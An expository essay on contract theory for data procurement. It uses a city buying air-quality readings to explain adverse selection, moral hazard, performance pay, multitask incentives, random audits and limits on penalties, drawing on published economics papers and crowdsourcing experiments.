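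In the characterisation, obedience determines how pay must vary with output but leaves its overall level open, because adding the same amount to every payment does not change what the agent wants to do. Truth-telling then determines the level. The city's menu sets only levels. Each contract pays the same whether the air data are excellent or made up, so it lacks the variation in pay that could have induced work.

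In one of the paper's examples, the solutions to hidden action and hidden productivity cannot be combined. Output is either high or low, and agents do not mind risk. If only the action is hidden, the principal can achieve the first-best. If only productivity is hidden, the principal can use flat payments that ask more of productive agents. When both are hidden, the bonus for high output must not fall as productivity rises, but the screening plan requires bonuses that do fall over part of the range. The principal then does best by offering everyone the same contract, under which the least productive agents do less than under screening alone and the more productive ones do more. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, also arrive at a single contract, for agents with limited liability whose private information satisfies a separability condition.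 A buyer who faces both problems may thus do best without the menu of contracts recommended in the screening literature.

A designer can sometimes work in steps, a procedure that Chade and Swinkels (2021) call decoupling in *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*. The designer first finds the cheapest way to induce each level of effort from each type, then treats that expense as the cost in an ordinary screening problem, and finally puts the payment schemes from the first step into the menu. The result is valid if recommended effort rises so quickly with ability that more able agents find their last bit of effort more unpleasant than less able agents do, even though they find any given task easier. Chade and Swinkels warn that "one cannot simply start from the presumption that decoupling works". The published version of the paper, by Swinkels, Chade and Castro-Pires (2024), gives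 simple tests for whether it does.

Decoupling does not help a designer who has solved only the screening problem, because the moral hazard problem must be solved first. Decoupling also requires a signal that responds to effort. In the city's case, no payment induces calibration, so the first step has no solution and there is no cost to carry into the second.

### When the gap does no harm

A menu of contracts can be enough if the buyer can verify the quality of what the seller delivers. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) analyses the classic case, the regulation of a firm. The regulator knows neither the firm's natural efficiency nor how hard its managers work to cut costs, but it can see the firm's accounts.

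In the simplest version, the recorded cost is C = β − e, where β is the firm's natural cost and e is its managers' effort. Suppose one firm has β = 8, another has β = 10, and a contract requires a recorded cost of 7. The first firm must put in 1 unit of effort and the second must put in 3. If either signed the contract and then chose a different effort, the regulator would see a recorded cost other than 7. The regulator can't observe effort directly, but a firm's choice of target fixes how much effort it must make. A double deviation is therefore impossible, and the cost of effort becomes part of what each type pays to meet the target.

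Economists therefore call this "false moral hazard". Gottlieb and Moreira, who cite Laffont and Martimort's textbook for the label, explain that the model reduces to pure adverse selection because effort and type determine the result exactly. *Nonparametric Identification of a Contract Model With Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Perrigne and Vuong, 2011) applies the same label to Laffont and Tirole's model. Castro-Pires and colleagues describe a similar outcome in part of their analysis. If varying output is costly for the agent, the best contracts set an exact target and pay for reaching it, so any deviation is visible. The moral hazard problem is then "effectively switched off", and all the agent's profit comes from its hidden type.

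Random disturbances do not necessarily bring the problem back. Laffont and Tirole (1988) recall that the best contract in their earlier model shares cost overruns with the firm at a fixed rate, and Gottlieb and Moreira credit later work with showing that, under certain conditions, a principal facing risk-neutral agents does as well with noise as without it. A regulator can tolerate somewhat inaccurate accounts as long as they respond to effort on average, but the number of readings in a file does not respond to effort even on average.

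Buyers can check some kinds of data directly. If the city were buying photographs of its street signs, it could look at each one, and an owner who delivered a sharp picture of the right sign would have done the work, however they got it. Air readings are harder to check, because the city could verify each one only with a reference instrument beside the sensor, and then it would not need the owner. So when a paper on data contracts makes quality or effort a term in the menu, that term can be enforced only if the buyer could prove a shortfall, as Liu and colleagues assume for their drones.

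### A contract that says "must"

*REAP* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2017) relies on the assumption in some places and drops it in others. The paper studies crowdsensing, in which a buyer collects measurements from many people's phones. Here the buyer wants the average of a sensitive quantity, such as daily exercise. To protect their privacy, participants add random noise to their numbers before sending them. A parameter ε measures how much they reveal. The noise has a typical size of γ/ε, where γ is the range of possible values, so a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

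The hidden type, θ, is how much a person cares about privacy. A participant who receives a payment p and reveals ε earns p − θε, which is the city's t − θq with privacy in place of readings. The buyer has a fixed budget and offers a menu of pairs (ε, p). Zhang and colleagues impose individual rationality and incentive compatibility (the truth-telling constraint) and derive the contracts that give the most accurate average the budget allows. In their simulations, they plot what three types would earn from every contract on the menu, and each type earns most from its own contract.

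The plots vary only the contract. The participants' work appears in a sentence about what happens after signing, when they "must report a privacy-preserving version of their sensing data" at the level they agreed. The payment formula does not enforce this requirement. A participant who signs for ε but secretly reveals a smaller ε′ still receives p, so they earn p − θε′ instead of p − θε, a gain of θ(ε − ε′).

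Suppose the paper's 200 simulated participants all have θ = 5 and the budget is 1,000. The best contract then pays each person 5 for ε = 1, and everyone just breaks even. A participant who instead uses ε′ = 0.1 adds ten times as much noise and loses only 0.5 in privacy, but still receives 5, for a net gain of 4.5. By the paper's formula, the error of the average grows with the square root of the sum of 1/ε² over all participants, so this one person raises it by 22 per cent. If 20 of the 200 do the same, the error more than triples. When several contracts are on offer, the sorting fails as well, because everyone can take the best-paid contract and then add heavy noise to their data.

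In a short discussion of practical implementation, Zhang and colleagues concede that a selfish participant whom the buyer cannot monitor may add more noise than the contract allows. Their remedy is a trusted phone app that controls the noise and lets the buyer monitor its level. The buyer could then verify ε, as it can the firm's accounts, and the menu would work as intended. The incentive scheme therefore depends on the app, which the paper's theorems do not cover. There is also some tension in the design. Participants add their own noise so that they don't have to trust the buyer, but the remedy requires them to accept software that reports to the buyer on what they do. Even then, the app controls only the noise, so a participant could still submit data from a run they never took.

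### What "adverse selection" covers

Zhang and colleagues keep adverse selection and moral hazard separate. Other designers, including Wen and colleagues, describe deliberate bad data as adverse selection and offer a menu of contracts to fix it. Myerson's Nobel lecture gives this usage some support, since it defines adverse selection as the problem of getting people to share information honestly, and a device that sends false readings is not doing that. But in Myerson's scheme, agents report what they already know before the mediator recommends anything, whereas a seller signing today cannot yet know what the sensor will show next month.

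Rasmusen (2005), in *Mechanism Design and Post-Contractual Hidden Knowledge*, notes that moral hazard with hidden knowledge is "also called post-contractual adverse selection", which is another source of confusion. An example is the owner who sees a reading of 80 and reports 30. Even that label doesn't fit an owner who leaves the sensor in a drawer, because the owner caused the data to be missing.

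The actions a model allows the seller are a more reliable guide than its label. *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems* describes pure adverse selection as the case in which the agent's only action is deciding whether to participate. A reader can test a data contract by changing the seller's conduct and seeing which terms in the seller's payoff change. A device in Wen and colleagues' model earns ρψr − cŝ − c₀, where r is the reward, cŝ is the cost of supplying data, and c₀ is a fixed cost. If the device sends junk that costs nothing to produce, cŝ disappears and r stays the same. At the midpoints of their simulation ranges, and leaving out c₀, a high-level device earns about 7,600 units of utility by supplying the data and about 102,000 by sending junk.

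## Can payment by results solve both problems, and at what cost?

The city's menu pays the same for invented readings as for genuine ones, so the city has to tie payment to something that depends on whether the owner did the work. It could check whether the readings fall after rain, or whether they roughly follow the official monitor across town. Payment would then rest on imperfect evidence, because either check can fail genuine readings and pass carefully invented ones.

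### Which evidence should affect pay

Suppose a contract already depends on one result, x, and the buyer could also observe a second signal, y. Holmstrom proved in 1979 that making pay depend on y can benefit both parties if and only if y carries information about the agent's action that x does not already contain. Economists call this the informativeness principle. In symbols, y is useless when the probability of seeing x and y after action a splits into two factors,

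f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

because the action then appears only in the factor without y.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) illustrates the rule with insurance against break-ins. If precautions make a break-in less likely but do not affect how much damage it causes, the insurer should charge a deductible for any break-in and cover the rest of the damage, because the size of the loss gives no further information about the precautions. In the 1979 paper's repairman example, a part outside the repairman's control can also break the machine, and the best contract pays him more for the same running time when that part caused the failure. The city should likewise be more lenient towards an odd-looking file if the street had a power cut that week.

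The principle holds however noisy the signal is. A buyer has to compensate a risk-averse seller for any uncertainty in the payment, but making the payment depend very slightly on a noisy signal adds almost no risk and still gives the seller some reason to work.

The strength of the response should follow the strength of the evidence. Suppose the city combines its checks into a single test, which 90 per cent of genuine files pass and 40 per cent of invented ones. A pass is then 2.25 times as likely to come from a genuine file as from an invented one, and a failure is six times as likely to come from an invented file. Holmström's formula for the best payment s after a given result is

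1/u′(s) = λ + μ(1 − f_L/f_H),

where u′ is the extra satisfaction the seller gets from another dollar, f_H and f_L are the probabilities of the result with and without work, and λ and μ are positive constants. The bracket is 0.56 for a pass and −5 for a failure. The best contract for a risk-averse owner is therefore close to a salary, with a modest supplement for passing and a heavy deduction for failing.

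*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result on moral hazard, but the principle does not establish how much a signal is worth to a data buyer, or whether it is worth the cost of collecting. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb argue that the gains from a more precise signal can fall towards zero as the agency problem weakens. *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design* considers an agent whom the principal must pay both to produce something and to announce honestly when it is ready, which is close to a seller who measures and then reports. In that setting, whether a variable belongs in the contract depends on the severity of the incentive problem as well as on how informative the variable is.

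### What risk costs

Holmström lists three cases in which hidden action costs the buyer nothing. In the first, results contain no randomness. In the second, the agent does not mind risk and can take on the whole gain or loss from the work in return for a fixed fee. In the third, some results are impossible under honest work. If a calibrated sensor is never wrong by more than 5 micrograms, an error of 20 proves that the owner skipped calibration, and the city can penalize it severely without ever punishing an honest owner.

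Outside these cases the seller has to bear some risk. A linear contract, which pays a fixed sum plus a share of the measured result, shows the cost most simply. Linear contracts are not the best possible in the basic model. Mirrlees showed that if the noise is normally distributed, a buyer can come arbitrarily close to the first-best with a flat payment and an extremely harsh penalty for extremely bad results. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic and explains why people avoid such cut-offs in practice. A salesperson with a monthly target has a reason to push sales into the next month once she has met the target or can see that she will miss it. A linear contract avoids this problem because each sale earns the same amount.

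Let effort e be worth e dollars to the buyer, who sees only x = e + ε, where ε is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ². The buyer pays αx + β. Effort costs the seller ce²/2. A coefficient r measures the seller's dislike of risk, so that a random payment with variance v is worth its average minus rv/2. The payment here has variance α²σ², and the seller values the contract at

αe + β − ce²/2 − rα²σ²/2.

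The seller works until another unit of effort costs as much as it earns, which gives e = α/c. The fixed sum β only moves money between the two parties, so the best α is the one that maximises their total gain, e − ce²/2 − rα²σ²/2. After substituting e = α/c, this becomes

α/c − α²/(2c) − rα²σ²/2,

and it is largest when

α = 1/(1 + rcσ²).

With c = 1 and rσ² = 1, the rate α is 0.5. The seller supplies half the first-best effort, and the total gain is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Reduced effort and risk each account for half of the loss. If the buyer set α = 1, the seller would supply full effort, but the risk would cost 0.5, which is the whole gain.

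Paying for results deals with the hidden action, but the formula for the rate also contains c, which is part of the seller's hidden type. A seller with c = 2 should get a rate of one third. If the buyer offered both contracts, each with a fixed sum that just let the intended seller break even, the low-cost seller would prefer the one meant for the high-cost seller.

### When the seller has little to lose

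An owner may not mind risk much for sums of around $100. The problem is that the city can refuse to pay but cannot realistically collect a fine. Contract theorists call this floor on payments limited liability.

Let the city pay a bonus B if the file passes the test and nothing if it fails. To keep the arithmetic short, owners here either calibrate every reading or invent every one. The city knows for now that it is dealing with a low-cost owner, for whom 100 genuine readings cost $100 and 100 invented ones cost $10. Honest work pays if

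0.9B − 100 ≥ 0.4B − 10,

so the bonus must be at least $180. The owner then receives 0.9 × 180 = $162 on average, and makes a profit of $62. Under the same rule, a high-cost owner's 40 readings cost $80 to collect and $4 to invent. The bonus must be $152, the average payment is $136.80 and the profit is $56.80.

These profits are information rents from the hidden action, and economists often call them liability rents. They arise even though the city knows each owner's cost. If the city could collect fines, it could pay the low-cost owner $118 for a pass and charge $62 for a failure. The owner would still work, because a pass would still be worth $180 more than a failure, but would only break even. The owner's $62 profit equals the fine the city cannot collect.

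The rent depends heavily on the quality of the test. If only 10 per cent of invented files passed, a bonus of $112.50 would be enough, and the low-cost owner would make $1.25 on work that costs $100. If 70 per cent passed, the bonus would have to be $450, and the owner would make $305.

### Offering both contracts at once

Now let the city again be ignorant of each owner's cost, and let it post both contracts. The average profits are:

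| Choice | Low-cost owner | High-cost owner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 genuine readings, $180 bonus | $62 | −$38 |
| 100 invented readings, $180 bonus | $62 | $62 |
| 40 genuine readings, $152 bonus | $96.80 | $56.80 |
| 40 invented readings, $152 bonus | $56.80 | $56.80 |

Each contract would induce honest work from the owner it was designed for, but each owner prefers the other's contract. The low-cost owner takes the small contract and works honestly, gaining $96.80. The high-cost owner takes the large contract and invents data, because that yields $62, compared with $56.80 for honest work under the small one. If two thirds of the owners are low-cost, as before, the city ends up with about $18 per owner.

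Raising either bonus makes the other contract fail. To win back the low-cost owners, the city could raise the large bonus to about $219, but a high-cost owner could then earn $77 by inventing 100 readings. Raising the small bonus to keep high-cost owners honest makes that contract more attractive to low-cost owners. The adjustments end with a large bonus of $260 and a small one of about $193. Everyone then works under the right contract, but a low-cost owner makes a profit of $134 and a high-cost owner $94. The city keeps $86 per owner, less than half of the $180 it would have kept under the original menu if nobody could invent readings.

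A single contract does better. If the city offers only one contract, with a $144 bonus for 80 readings, low-cost owners do the work and high-cost owners make up their readings. The city earns $108 on average, although it knows that a third of its files are made up. Getting every owner to work under one contract would take about 52 readings for a $198 bonus, and would leave the city $67. Of these contracts, the most profitable is therefore one under which some owners cheat.

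The city could gain about $3 more per owner by also offering a flat $49.60 for sending no data. High-cost owners would be just willing to accept, since they would earn the same amount by inventing data, and each of them would cost the city $8 less. People without a sensor would take the offer too, but they could already earn $49.60 under the bonus contract.

Castro-Pires and colleagues find a similar pair of contracts in one of their examples, where agents do not mind risk and can produce extreme results at lower cost than middling ones. Under certain conditions, the principal offers a constant wage and a contract that pays only for the highest outcome. Less productive agents choose the wage and produce the minimum, while more productive agents choose the other contract and always produce the highest outcome.

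### What is known about the joint problem

The city's two bonuses were each the cheapest way to induce work from one type. Finding such payments is the first step of decoupling. In the model of Chade and Swinkels, the agent dislikes risk and has unlimited liability. When decoupling is valid, each type's payment has the form that Holmstrom derived for moral hazard alone, and under mild conditions the two problems reinforce each other and push effort further below the efficient level. They prove that decoupling works if the agent's alternative to signing is good enough. The published version adds an algorithm that computes the decoupled solution and checks whether it is valid. In the city's case the check fails, because high-cost owners invent data under the other type's contract.

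Gottlieb and Moreira explain why a buyer facing sellers with limited liability might offer a single contract instead of a menu. Their sellers are risk-neutral and may differ in any way in their costs and chances of success. If the buyer removes every contract from a menu except the one with the strongest incentive, everybody still signs, because no payment can be negative and some action costs nothing. The buyer then gains in two ways. Sellers work at least as hard, because the remaining bonus is the largest, and they cost less for the same work, because they can no longer pick whichever contract pays more for what they intend to do.

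The argument requires that all agents rank the contracts' incentives in the same order, which they always do when the result is simply pass or fail. It can break down if even the least costly action costs the agent something. It also leaves out the number of readings in the file, which is verifiable and which the city can use. If the city fixed that number at 100, the theorem would suggest one bonus for all sellers, but it does not settle whether contracts for different numbers of readings might help. Gottlieb and Moreira argue that their result may explain why procurement agencies rarely use the menus that theory recommends.

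Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, study a buyer and a seller whose two problems look unrelated. The seller privately knows its cost per unit, θ. It can also make a hidden effort e, which is the probability of reducing a fixed cost that both parties can observe. Effort costs the seller ψ(e), and the cost does not depend on θ. To induce e, the seller's reward for success must equal the marginal cost ψ′(e). The seller therefore expects eψ′(e) and spends ψ(e), which leaves a liability rent of

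R(e) = eψ′(e) − ψ(e).

Limited liability prevents the buyer from dealing with θ by adjusting quantities and with e by setting a bonus that is the same for everyone, because the total profit the seller earns from its private knowledge of θ has to be at least R(e). A very efficient seller earns a large information rent anyway, so the buyer can put that rent at risk, as if the seller had posted a bond, and obtain first-best effort at no additional cost. A less efficient seller earns too little rent for this. The buyer then asks for less effort but distorts the quantity less than pure screening would, and may offer the same quantity to a range of high-cost sellers.

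This is moderately good news for data buyers, since the profit that a menu has to leave to good sellers can also serve as the money they stand to lose. The city's case is harder for two reasons. The hidden effort is producing the readings, so a high-cost owner saves more by cheating. The $40 rent that the menu gives a low-cost owner is also less than the $62 needed to keep that owner honest.

Finding the best contract can also be computationally hard. If the principal knows the agent's type, a computer can find the best contract quickly by solving one linear program per action. In *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) prove that when types are hidden, finding either the best single contract or the best menu is APX-hard, even with only five actions. This means that even getting within some fixed percentage of the best profit is NP-hard,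 so no fast algorithm can do it in every case unless P equals NP. The problem is hard when there are many types and many outcomes, but a fast algorithm exists if either number is small. The city's problem is easy because it has only two types and a pass/fail test.

A buyer might settle for a linear contract, which is easy to compute. Guruganesh and colleagues show that when all types have the same costs, the best linear contract is guaranteed to earn on the order of 1/(n log T) of the first-best gain, and that no better general guarantee exists. They also give an example in which a menu of contracts doubles the profit of the best single contract, but they leave open whether the gap can grow without limit.

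Measuring results also has a direct cost, which falls hardest on small sellers. *Learning Principal-Agent Contracts for Equitable Smallholder Carbon Farming under Moral Hazard* (Bharadwaj and Narahari, 2026) simulates a company that pays farmers to store carbon in their soil and sells the credits. The company can see which practices a farmer adopts but not how much effort the farmer puts into them. If it pays for adoption alone, farmers put the minimum effort, set at 20 per cent, into any practice that would not pay for itself. If it also pays R per tonne of stored carbon, a farmer makes a full effort whenever y + cR ≥ k, where y is the value of the improved harvest, c the carbon stored and k the cost, all per hectare.

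Bharadwaj and Narahari train a reinforcement-learning algorithm to find the single contract for all farmers that is most profitable for the company. The contract achieves 87.7 per cent of the first-best level of adoption on large farms, but only 8.2 per cent on smallholdings. Part of the cost of measuring and verifying the carbon does not depend on the farm's size. When they make this cost proportional to area, the gap disappears. In the city's case, a $30 test would take a much larger share of the value of 40 readings than of 100.

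### What the test leaves out

Owners who take real readings can still skip calibration, which costs a low-cost owner $50 per 100 readings instead of $100. Suppose that uncalibrated files pass the test as often as calibrated ones, because the test can't detect drift in a file that otherwise looks like real air data. With the $180 bonus, the owner then makes $112 by skipping calibration and $62 by doing it, so the bonus stops owners from inventing readings but does nothing for accuracy. If only 70 per cent of uncalibrated files passed, the owner would still gain by skipping calibration. To prevent this, the city would have to raise the bonus to $250, which would double the owner's profit from calibrating to $125.

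Economists call a job with several such components a multitask problem. Holmström met one in data collection before he became an economist. Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, hired him at 23 to run a model that would help headquarters decide which factories to invest in. The people supplying the figures wanted to know which numbers would get their own factory the investment. After some months, he concluded that the project was misguided and suggested dropping it.

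Usually the measured part of the job improves and the rest suffers. Holmström cites the bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded managers for selling more products to existing customers, some of whom had accounts opened by managers without their knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where the authorities used test scores to judge schools, an investigation of the 2009 tests found cheating in 44 of 56 schools.

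This problem doesn't depend on risk. Suppose an owner can spend effort e₁ on better readings or e₂ on making the file look good. The city values only e₁, but its measure is e₁ + e₂, and effort costs the owner (e₁² + e₂²)/2. If the city pays a rate α on the measure, the owner sets both efforts equal to α. The total gain is α − α², which peaks at 0.25 when α = 0.5, compared with 0.5 if the city could pay for e₁ alone. At a rate of 1, the cost of e₂ cancels the entire gain from e₁.

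Zhang, Gu and colleagues, in *Multi-Dimensional Incentive Mechanism in Mobile Crowdsourcing with Moral Hazard*, apply the theory to people who send data from their phones. They assume linear payments and work out a rate for each task. If s is the list of rates, β lists the value of each task to the buyer, C describes the costs of effort and Σ the measurement noise, the best rates are

s = (I + ηCΣ)⁻¹β,

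where I is the identity matrix and η is the user's dislike of risk. With one task, this is the earlier formula again, multiplied by the value of the task.

Suppose the two tasks are taking care over each reading, which the city measures with noise, and taking many readings, which it can count exactly. Each task has a value of 1 and a cost coefficient of 1, and η times the noise in measuring care is also 1. If the tasks did not compete for the owner's time, the best rates would be 0.5 for care and 1 for quantity. If they do compete, with an off-diagonal entry of 0.5 in C, the best rate for care is still 0.5, but the best rate for quantity drops to 0.75. At a quantity rate of 1, the owner would spend no effort on care. At 0.75, the owner spends one sixth of a unit on care, compared with a first-best of two thirds.

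So a buyer can improve quality by paying less for quantity. Zhang and colleagues consider the extreme case, where the buyer can't measure care at all and the two tasks are perfect substitutes. The best rate for both is then zero. A firm can put its employees on a salary and supervise them in other ways, but it is hard to see why strangers who supply sensor data would take care for a flat fee.

The paper tests its contracts only in simulations, where the general multitask contract ranks fifth out of six by the buyer's payoff. The flat payment ranks higher, but this is misleading because its formula assumes that users make the first-best effort, whereas users whose pay doesn't depend on performance would make none. Three other schemes also rank higher, but they use different assumptions about noise and costs that make the problem easier, so their rank doesn't show that they are better contracts.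 The multitask contract does earn the buyer more than the remaining scheme, which rewards a single task.

### Performance pay in experiments

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tested payment by results on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The basic payment for every task was $0.50. In the first experiment, 1,000 workers proofread an article into which the researchers had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. Some workers could earn $1 more by finding at least 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found. Some got the extra $1 whatever they did, and some got no bonus. The researchers also told half of the workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee the basic payment.

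Without that guarantee, workers with the performance bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who received the unconditional $1 did equally well, but cost $1.50 each instead of $0.97. The extra $1 may have motivated them because workers already see an ordinary flat fee as payment for performance. Requesters on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work, which costs the worker the payment and damages their approval rating, so a higher fee gives workers more to lose. Consistent with this explanation, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes when their basic payment was guaranteed.

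The size of the bonus mattered more than the target. In follow-up experiments with the same task, targets of 25 and 75 per cent gave similar improvements, though the improvement at 25 per cent was only marginally significant, and a target of 100 per cent gave no clear improvement. A five-cent bonus had little or no effect, and workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar. Ho and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies disagreed. In one, a three-cent bonus on a thirty-cent task made little difference. Another compared several bonuses, all larger than the basic payment, but had no group without a bonus.

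In the next experiment, workers looked at 20 pairs of images and decided whether the images in each pair were identical. The researchers assigned 200 workers to each of four payment schemes. Workers who could earn $1 for getting 80 per cent right did better than the other three groups, including the one that received $1 unconditionally.

Two other tasks showed no such gain. When 220 workers transcribed handwriting, those without a bonus already got 95.2 per cent of the words right, which left little room for improvement. When 400 workers transcribed short recordings of speakers with heavy accents, those without a bonus got only 75.4 per cent right. But bonuses for reaching 80, 85 or 90 per cent made no significant difference, apparently because the workers could not make out the words however hard they listened.

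The relationship between time and quality also differed across the four tasks. An additional minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct answers on the images, but time and accuracy were not significantly related in either transcription task. These are correlations from only four tasks, so they are suggestive at best. Still, they are consistent with the obedience constraint, which no bonus can satisfy if effort does not change the chance of success. Ho and colleagues recommend that buyers first run a small pilot at a flat fee and plot time against quality, since a bonus is worth trying only if the two rise together.

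The researchers could count the mistakes because they had planted them, but a city buying air readings could run such a pilot only if it already had a way to score the readings.

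## How often must the buyer check, and how large must the penalty be?

A buyer that cannot test every file can inspect some of them and penalize any cheating it finds. Suppose every sensor stores a log of what it measured. After an owner delivers the season's file and before the city pays, the city may send a technician to compare the file with the log and test the sensor against a reference instrument. Each visit costs the city $30. Suppose also, for now, that the technician's findings are always correct. If the technician finds invented readings, the city withholds the payment and the owner owes a fine.

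Let p now be the chance of a visit and F the fine. An owner who invents all q readings, at 10 cents each, keeps the payment t if no technician comes and loses F if one does. The owner's expected profit is

(1 − p)t − pF − 0.1q = t − 0.1q − p(t + F).

If honest work would earn the owner U, inventing does not pay as long as

p ≥ (t − 0.1q − U)/(t + F).

The top of the fraction is the gain from cheating when nobody checks, and the bottom is what a visit costs a cheat.

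The city's menu pays $140 for 100 readings and $80 for 40. A high-cost owner earns nothing from honest work and can cheat under either contract, so the visit rate p must be at least the larger of 130/(140 + F) and 76/(80 + F), where F is the penalty. A low-cost owner earns $40 honestly, so inventing the large file gains them only $90 more. The table gives the lowest visit rate that deters each kind of cheating.

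| Fine | High-cost owner, large contract | High-cost owner, small contract | Low-cost owner, large contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 93% | 95% | 64% |
| $100 | 54% | 42% | 38% |
| $510 | 20% | 13% | 14% |
| $2,460 | 5% | 3% | 3% |

The city must visit owners at the highest rate in the row. With no fine, that rate is 95 per cent, which costs $28.50 per owner out of the $180 it expected to earn. A $510 fine lowers the rate to 20 per cent and the cost to $6 per owner.

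The high-cost owner is the hardest to deter because the menu leaves that owner no information rent. A low-cost owner who cheats risks a $40 profit, while a high-cost owner risks only a payment that would just have covered the cost of honest work. Because the city leaves this owner no rent, it must make more visits. If it added $10 to both payments, the inspection rate it needs without a fine would fall from 95 to 87 per cent. At $30 a visit, that saves only $2.50 per owner, and the raise would pay for itself only if a visit cost more than $120.

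An owner might mix a few invented readings into a genuine file. If the technician compares one reading, chosen at random, an owner who invents a fifth of the file gets a fifth of the gain from inventing all of it and runs a fifth of the risk of being caught, so the same visit rate is enough to deter this. Comparing more readings makes small frauds even less attractive. Skipping calibration saves less than inventing readings, so a visit rate that stops invention also stops owners from skipping calibration, provided the technician tests the sensor and the penalty is the same.

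### Checking at random

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) introduced economists' standard model of costly audits. One party has a random income that the other can see only through a costly audit. In the basic version, the contract fixes in advance which income reports lead to an audit. The best contract then resembles a loan. The borrower pays a fixed sum when income is high, and when income is low it reports this and is audited, as a firm is in bankruptcy.

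Townsend then let chance decide whether an audit follows. Suppose income is either high or low and the lender audits every claim of low income. A borrower with high income who lies loses everything, which is much worse than paying the agreed sum. This threat is stronger than necessary, so the lender can audit only some of the claims without tempting the borrower to lie, and the two can share the savings. If there is no limit to how severe the punishment can be, the audit rate can be as close to zero as the parties like, but never zero. As F grows, the city's formula behaves the same way.

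In Townsend's model, nobody chooses the income, so it is a hidden fact and the only possible misconduct is misreporting it. This matches an owner whose sensor shows 80 micrograms and who reports 30. The deterrence calculation is the same whether the owner lied about a measurement or never took it, because a visit exposes both.

In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, Mookherjee and Png (1989) study a government that can observe a taxpayer's income only at a cost. They show that in very general circumstances it should audit some reports at random and reward the audited taxpayers it finds truthful. The city could also use a reward in place of the fine. Suppose it pays $5 for a 40-reading file, plus $375 if a technician visits and finds the file genuine. If technicians visit one owner in five, an honest owner still receives $80 on average. An owner who invents the file expects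 0.8 × 5 = $4, exactly what inventing it costs. No owner ever owes the city money, but an honest owner now receives only $5 for a season of work four times out of five, and few people would accept that without a large premium for the risk.

### When the check makes mistakes

Suppose that the buyer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the honest files it checks, perhaps because a log is corrupt. With a $510 fine and visits to one owner in five, an honest high-cost owner has a 1 per cent chance of losing the $80 payment and paying the fine. The expected loss is 0.01 × 590 = $5.90. This owner was only breaking even, so they will not sign unless the pay rises.

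The error also disrupts the sorting. An honest low-cost owner now expects $33.50 from the large contract and $34.10 from the small one, because a false alarm costs more on the large contract. To restore the sorting, the city has to raise the payments to about $147 and $86 and, because higher payments make cheating more tempting, visit 21 per cent of owners. Its average spending hardly changes, because wrongful fines on honest owners offset the increase, but the owners bear the extra risk.

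A bigger fine does not reduce this expected loss. With a fine of $12,860, the city could visit just 1 per cent of owners, but an honest high-cost owner would still lose $6.47 on average, because they would have a 1-in-2,000 chance of being wrongly fined. Townsend's argument for rare checks and harsh punishments depends on checks that never err.

A buyer can limit false alarms by setting the highest chance it will accept of blaming an innocent supplier, then using the test that catches the most guilty ones within that limit. Ge and Zhu (2022) apply this approach in *Accountability and Insurance in IoT Supply Chain* to a buyer who suspects that a component in a connected device is faulty. For repeated pass-or-fail trials, the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that the best such test counts successes and blames the supplier if the count falls below a threshold. In one of their examples, a sound face-recognition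 system identifies 90 per cent of registered faces. Suppose the buyer runs 20 trials and blames the supplier for 15 successes or fewer. It will wrongly blame the supplier of a sound system 4 per cent of the time. If damage has cut the system's accuracy to 70 per cent, the buyer will catch it 76 per cent of the time. Raising the cutoff to 16 successes would catch 89 per cent of these damaged systems, but the buyer would also blame the supplier for 13 per cent of sound ones.

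If d is the chance that a visit exposes an invented file and a is the chance that it condemns an honest one, a seller under a given contract does the work when

p(d − a)(t + F) ≥ the extra cost of honest work.

This is the obedience constraint again, with t + F as the gap between the two payments. Missed frauds and false alarms both shrink the left side, so the buyer has to compensate by checking more often or setting a larger penalty.

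### Fines that the buyer cannot collect

Residents have limited liability, so the city can hardly collect $510 from one over an $80 contract. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025), a model of costly audits, includes a similar limit. Without an audit, the principal can take no more than the agent has already advanced, and with one it can take no more than the agent owns. If the city can only withhold the payment, F is zero and the city must go back to visiting 95 per cent of owners, unless it asks for a deposit at signing.

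Suppliers who sell in bulk have more to lose, and a contract can set a penalty for them. Ge and Zhu consider a firm whose inferior distance sensor earns $200 if the firm describes it honestly and $250 if it passes the sensor off as a better one. The buyer accepts 50 per cent of offers of the inferior sensor and 80 per cent of offers of the better one, and holds the supplier of a sensor described as better to account 30 per cent of the time. If the firm pays no penalty when honest, it earns an average of 0.5 × 200 = $100 by being honest and 0.8 × (250 − 0.3C) by lying, where C is the penalty, so C has to be at least $417. Ge and Zhu also cap C at $833, because they require that a supplier who lies should not lose money on average. That cap is hard to justify, because a participation constraint normally protects sellers who behave as the contract intends, and a buyer has no reason to protect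 a liar from losses.

The law sets a more serious cap. English courts refuse to enforce a penalty clause, a term that makes a party pay an excessive sum for breaking a contract. For a century they asked whether the sum was a genuine advance estimate of the loss or a threat meant to deter. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). According to HSF Kramer's *Supreme Court rewrites English law rule on penalties* (2015), the test had led courts to strike down terms unnecessarily and unjustly. Courts now ask whether the burden is "out of all proportion" to the innocent party's legitimate interest in seeing the contract performed. The judges kept the rule against penalties and rejected the argument that it was antiquated, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

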